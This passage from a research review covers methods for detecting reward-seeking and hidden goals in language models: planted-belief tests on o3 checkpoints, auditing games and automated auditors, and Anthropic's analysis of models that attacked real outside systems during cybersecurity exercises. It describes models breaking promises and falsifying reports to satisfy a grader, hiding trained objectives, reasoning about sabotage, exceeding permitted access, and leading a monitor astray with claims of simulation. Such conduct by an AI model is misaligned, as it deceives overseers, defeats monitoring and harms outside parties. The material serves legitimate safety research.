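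The next experiment replaced coding style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

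| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it was trained on any of the documents. Teaching it that the grader rewards completion therefore didn't make it less honest, but teaching it that the grader rewards honesty stopped most of the lying. In the second case it also believed that the leadership wanted the task finished, so it was following the grader both times. A developer who saw only the 9% result might have concluded that the model valued keeping its word.

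In one transcript, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests that would fail without the tool, and that it should make the promise and break it. The late checkpoint also had the larger gap on a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

### How far the o3 results go

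The gap clearly grew on the short Python tasks and in the coding style of the promise test. On a set of ordinary programming exercises, the estimated probability that it had grown was between 60% and 81%, depending on the opposing party. On coding tasks that included a moral dilemma, the gap between grader and users had probably shrunk.

The gap might have grown because later checkpoints were better at remembering the documents. They did mention the planted preferences more often, even in answers of similar length. The researchers repeated the analysis using only attempts in which the model had recalled the preferences correctly, and the average gap still grew. But this check is limited, because on ten of the tests the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts, and on several it kept none. Longer reasoning and the choice of statistical scale didn't explain the growth.

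These results come from one training run, mostly on short tasks. The method also assumes that the documents change only the intended beliefs. A small gap is hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to recall the documents or may not have believed them. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training considerably before the method worked reliably. They searched about 80,000 attempts and found one that showed signs that the model suspected the information was planted. A more capable model might become suspicious more often, or keep its suspicions out of its reasoning.

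The lack of safety training also affects how well the results apply to the released o3. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* compares the released model with the checkpoints on a simple task where the prompt asks for one kind of number but hints that another kind earns more reward. The released o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint. The researchers said they couldn't tell how much of the tendency later training had removed and how much it had only masked.

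### Searching for an unknown goal

An auditor can only plant beliefs to test a specific suspicion. Often the auditor has none and has to ask more generally whether something is wrong with the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can answer that broader question. They trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it without knowing what was wrong. Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and found the objective by searching the data, analyzing the model's internal features, and trying unusual prompts. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

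Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents about roughly fifty reward-model biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes or for numbers with needless decimal places. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited all but five of these biases, and it began to exploit those five as well. A general aim of pleasing reward models would explain this more easily than a collection of separately reinforced habits would. Finally, they trained the model not to reveal the objective.

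After the last stage, the rebuilt model almost never revealed the secret, even to a questioner that knew it. In the original study, making the model write the user's next message instead of its own revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely did so in 11.4%. On the rebuilt model, the rates for both of these indirect methods were close to zero.

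Looking inside the model was more promising. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. One feature became active when the model added a needless decimal place, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, and also when it processed the documents about biases. The model had apparently linked these different behaviours. But the same feature also responds to chemistry and technology in ordinary text. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they aren't sure that finding the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't know.

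### Automated audits

An AI system can run many more investigations than a human team. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that solved the original game in 13% of attempts. The investigator tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a similar investigator on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. The investigator could make up to ten guesses after each investigation, and it succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write many openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity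 helped less, and one meant to make the target more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded about 85% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training to conceal it. A goal that a model picks up through reward doesn't come with a document describing it, so the models that learned from examples may be closer to what developers face.

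At these success rates, an audit that finds nothing should change a developer's mind only a little. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit would find it 35.5% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to 6.7%, or to 4.5% with the success rate of the best tool. Even these figures overstate the audit's value, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of ten guesses is right.

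Auditors do better when a model doesn't hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, mixed them with two harmless versions, and gave an auditor about 2,100 test conversations per model. The auditor correctly identified all five within two hours. An automated report alone exposed only one saboteur. It flagged the other two in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid those warnings because the harmless versions also misbehaved occasionally.

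### Reading what a model writes

One of the saboteurs received a demand to release an AI model without permission. It wrote that its real goal was sabotage and that a release would cause a security incident. But it also considered that the demand might be a test, and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom later. It refused, which was the correct action, and only its reasoning revealed its goal.

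A model doesn't always write down such a motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about their grader in 30% to 32% of attempts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of attempts, they acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it. The opposite error is also possible, because a model can think about its grader and then do what the user asked.

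Even explicit reasoning can leave a model's deeper motive unclear. In the toy environment, the late o3 checkpoint sometimes followed the reward hint after reading that this would be misaligned, and even after a warning that a person would review its reasoning, which it speculated was a bluff. It didn't follow hints labelled "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't obeying just any hint. One commenter argued that a schemer would never reveal itself for so small a gain. A researcher on the project replied that a schemer could correctly expect to get away with it, because developers seldom retrain a model heavily over such a minor lapse. The test with planted beliefs can't settle this either, because a schemer and a model that simply wants reward would both follow the grader.

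### Looking at internal activity

Internal activity can reveal thoughts that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 reports signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training attempts, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Researchers could also tell from Claude Fable 5's internal activity whether it was in an environment that was easy to exploit for reward, and this difference in activity became clearer during training.

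A model can represent its grader without aiming to satisfy it. Researchers can get better evidence of the model's goal by intervening on that representation. When they steered Fable 5's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was affecting what the model did. The model could still have been using it for an honest purpose, such as working out what an unclear task required.

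### Anthropic's four incidents

When a model does something unexpected, developers have to use these methods without already knowing which goal it learned. In 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional organisation's computers. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The models then took harmful actions against outside organisations, in runs lasting 10 to 34 hours.

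Anthropic's first report, in July, concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this conclusion in a later assessment, saying it shouldn't have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about their beliefs. The assessment instead says that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic found no sign that they had any goal beyond the task.

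The models described their situations differently:

| Model | What it said about the systems it attacked |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated |
| An internal research model | They belonged to a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real, but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise |

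To test these accounts, Anthropic restarted the first three models partway through their transcripts with altered evidence. Like the test with planted beliefs, this shows whether a model's behaviour changes when it has reason to believe something different.

Mythos 5's stated belief about whether the systems were real had little effect on its actions. At the point where it was about to commit to a harmful plan, stronger evidence that the systems were real increased how often it said they might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%. It acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of reruns with or without the stronger evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet always stopped it from taking its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of reruns.

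Mythos 5 could also interpret the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but 40% of the time when given three steps earlier. The model's own recent activity seems to have led it to continue.

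Opus 4.7 responded instead to evidence about whether it had permission. It acted against the outside system in 69% of unaltered reruns, and in 67% after reading a record showing that the company had existed for years. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and those cases were mostly harmless reading of pages. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. However, the model hardly ever checked whether it had permission unless something prompted it to.

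The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but this is weak evidence of concern for outsiders. When Anthropic reran the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In another experiment, the instructions let the model end the exercise without penalty if it had become impossible. The model always did so within four steps of losing its original target, so its persistence depended partly on having no acceptable way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the testing software prevented it.

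Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences, but this added only weak evidence. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated, the translation suggested that those surroundings were real. The translations can contain made-up details, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own.

One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's written reasoning, but only about 1% when it could. The reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation, which misled the monitor into concluding that no real harm was possible. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to hide its actions.

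### What the earlier tests missed

Anthropic had audited its models before release, but had never given them a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. It has since built simulations of such exercises. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs of these simulations, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

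These figures are difficult to interpret because in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had written, correctly, that the situation was at least partly fake. A model that would never knowingly harm a real person could get the same score as one that convinces itself that nobody is real.

Anthropic also looked for a cause in Mythos 5's training. It found milder cases of reasoning around a rule in 3.4% of the model's attempts early in training by reward and 2.0% late in it. This decline suggests that such reasoning did not usually earn more reward than the alternatives. In some computer-use tasks, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website was simulated. It did this more than most recent models, but less often as training went on. Those websites really were simulated, so training may have given it a habit of assuming the same elsewhere.

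Another possible cause is that Anthropic removed several deliberately impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure, from the training of the final version of Mythos 5. It did so partly because it suspected the tasks were making the model lazy, and it now considers the removal a mistake. Anthropic later resumed training from a copy saved partway through, using a wider range of tasks that taught appropriate limits. That version averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

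This suggests a remedy more clearly than it shows the cause. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had worse average scores than Mythos 5 on the same scale, yet took severely harmful actions in only 21% and 22% of the simulated exercises. So biased reasoning alone can't explain why Mythos 5 took such actions much more often. The models were also trained on different tasks, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one difference. Anthropic concluded that it could not name a single root cause.

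### What each method can rule out

The methods give different kinds of evidence, and a reassuring result usually excludes less than an alarming one:

| Finding | What it rules out on the tasks tested | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with opposite beliefs both follow the grader | That fixed habits or loyalty to the developer fully explain the behaviour | Whether the grader's approval is the aim or a means |
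| Copies with opposite beliefs behave alike | Strong reward-seeking, provided the copies recall and believe the documents | Reward-seeking that the planted beliefs did not affect |
| The model writes that it wants to satisfy the grader | That the grader never entered its reasoning | Whether that thought caused the action |
| Steering away from a representation of the grader changes behaviour | That the representation has no effect | Whether the model values reward |
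| New evidence changes what the model says but not what it does | That the stated belief controls the action | What does control it |
| An audit finds nothing | Frequent, open misbehaviour in the situations covered | Concealed goals and behaviour in other situations |

Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. A model that leaves its motive out of its reasoning may still act differently when its beliefs about the grader change, and a goal may be detectable in a model's internal activity even if the model disbelieves planted documents. But researchers have mostly checked these methods on models they had given the goal themselves, often with fairly little imitation training. The Apollo and OpenAI researchers warn that such training probably instils surface patterns rather than deep preferences. A goal that develops during long training by reward might be easier to detect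 because it affects more of what the model does, or harder because the model has had more practice at pursuing it while scoring well.
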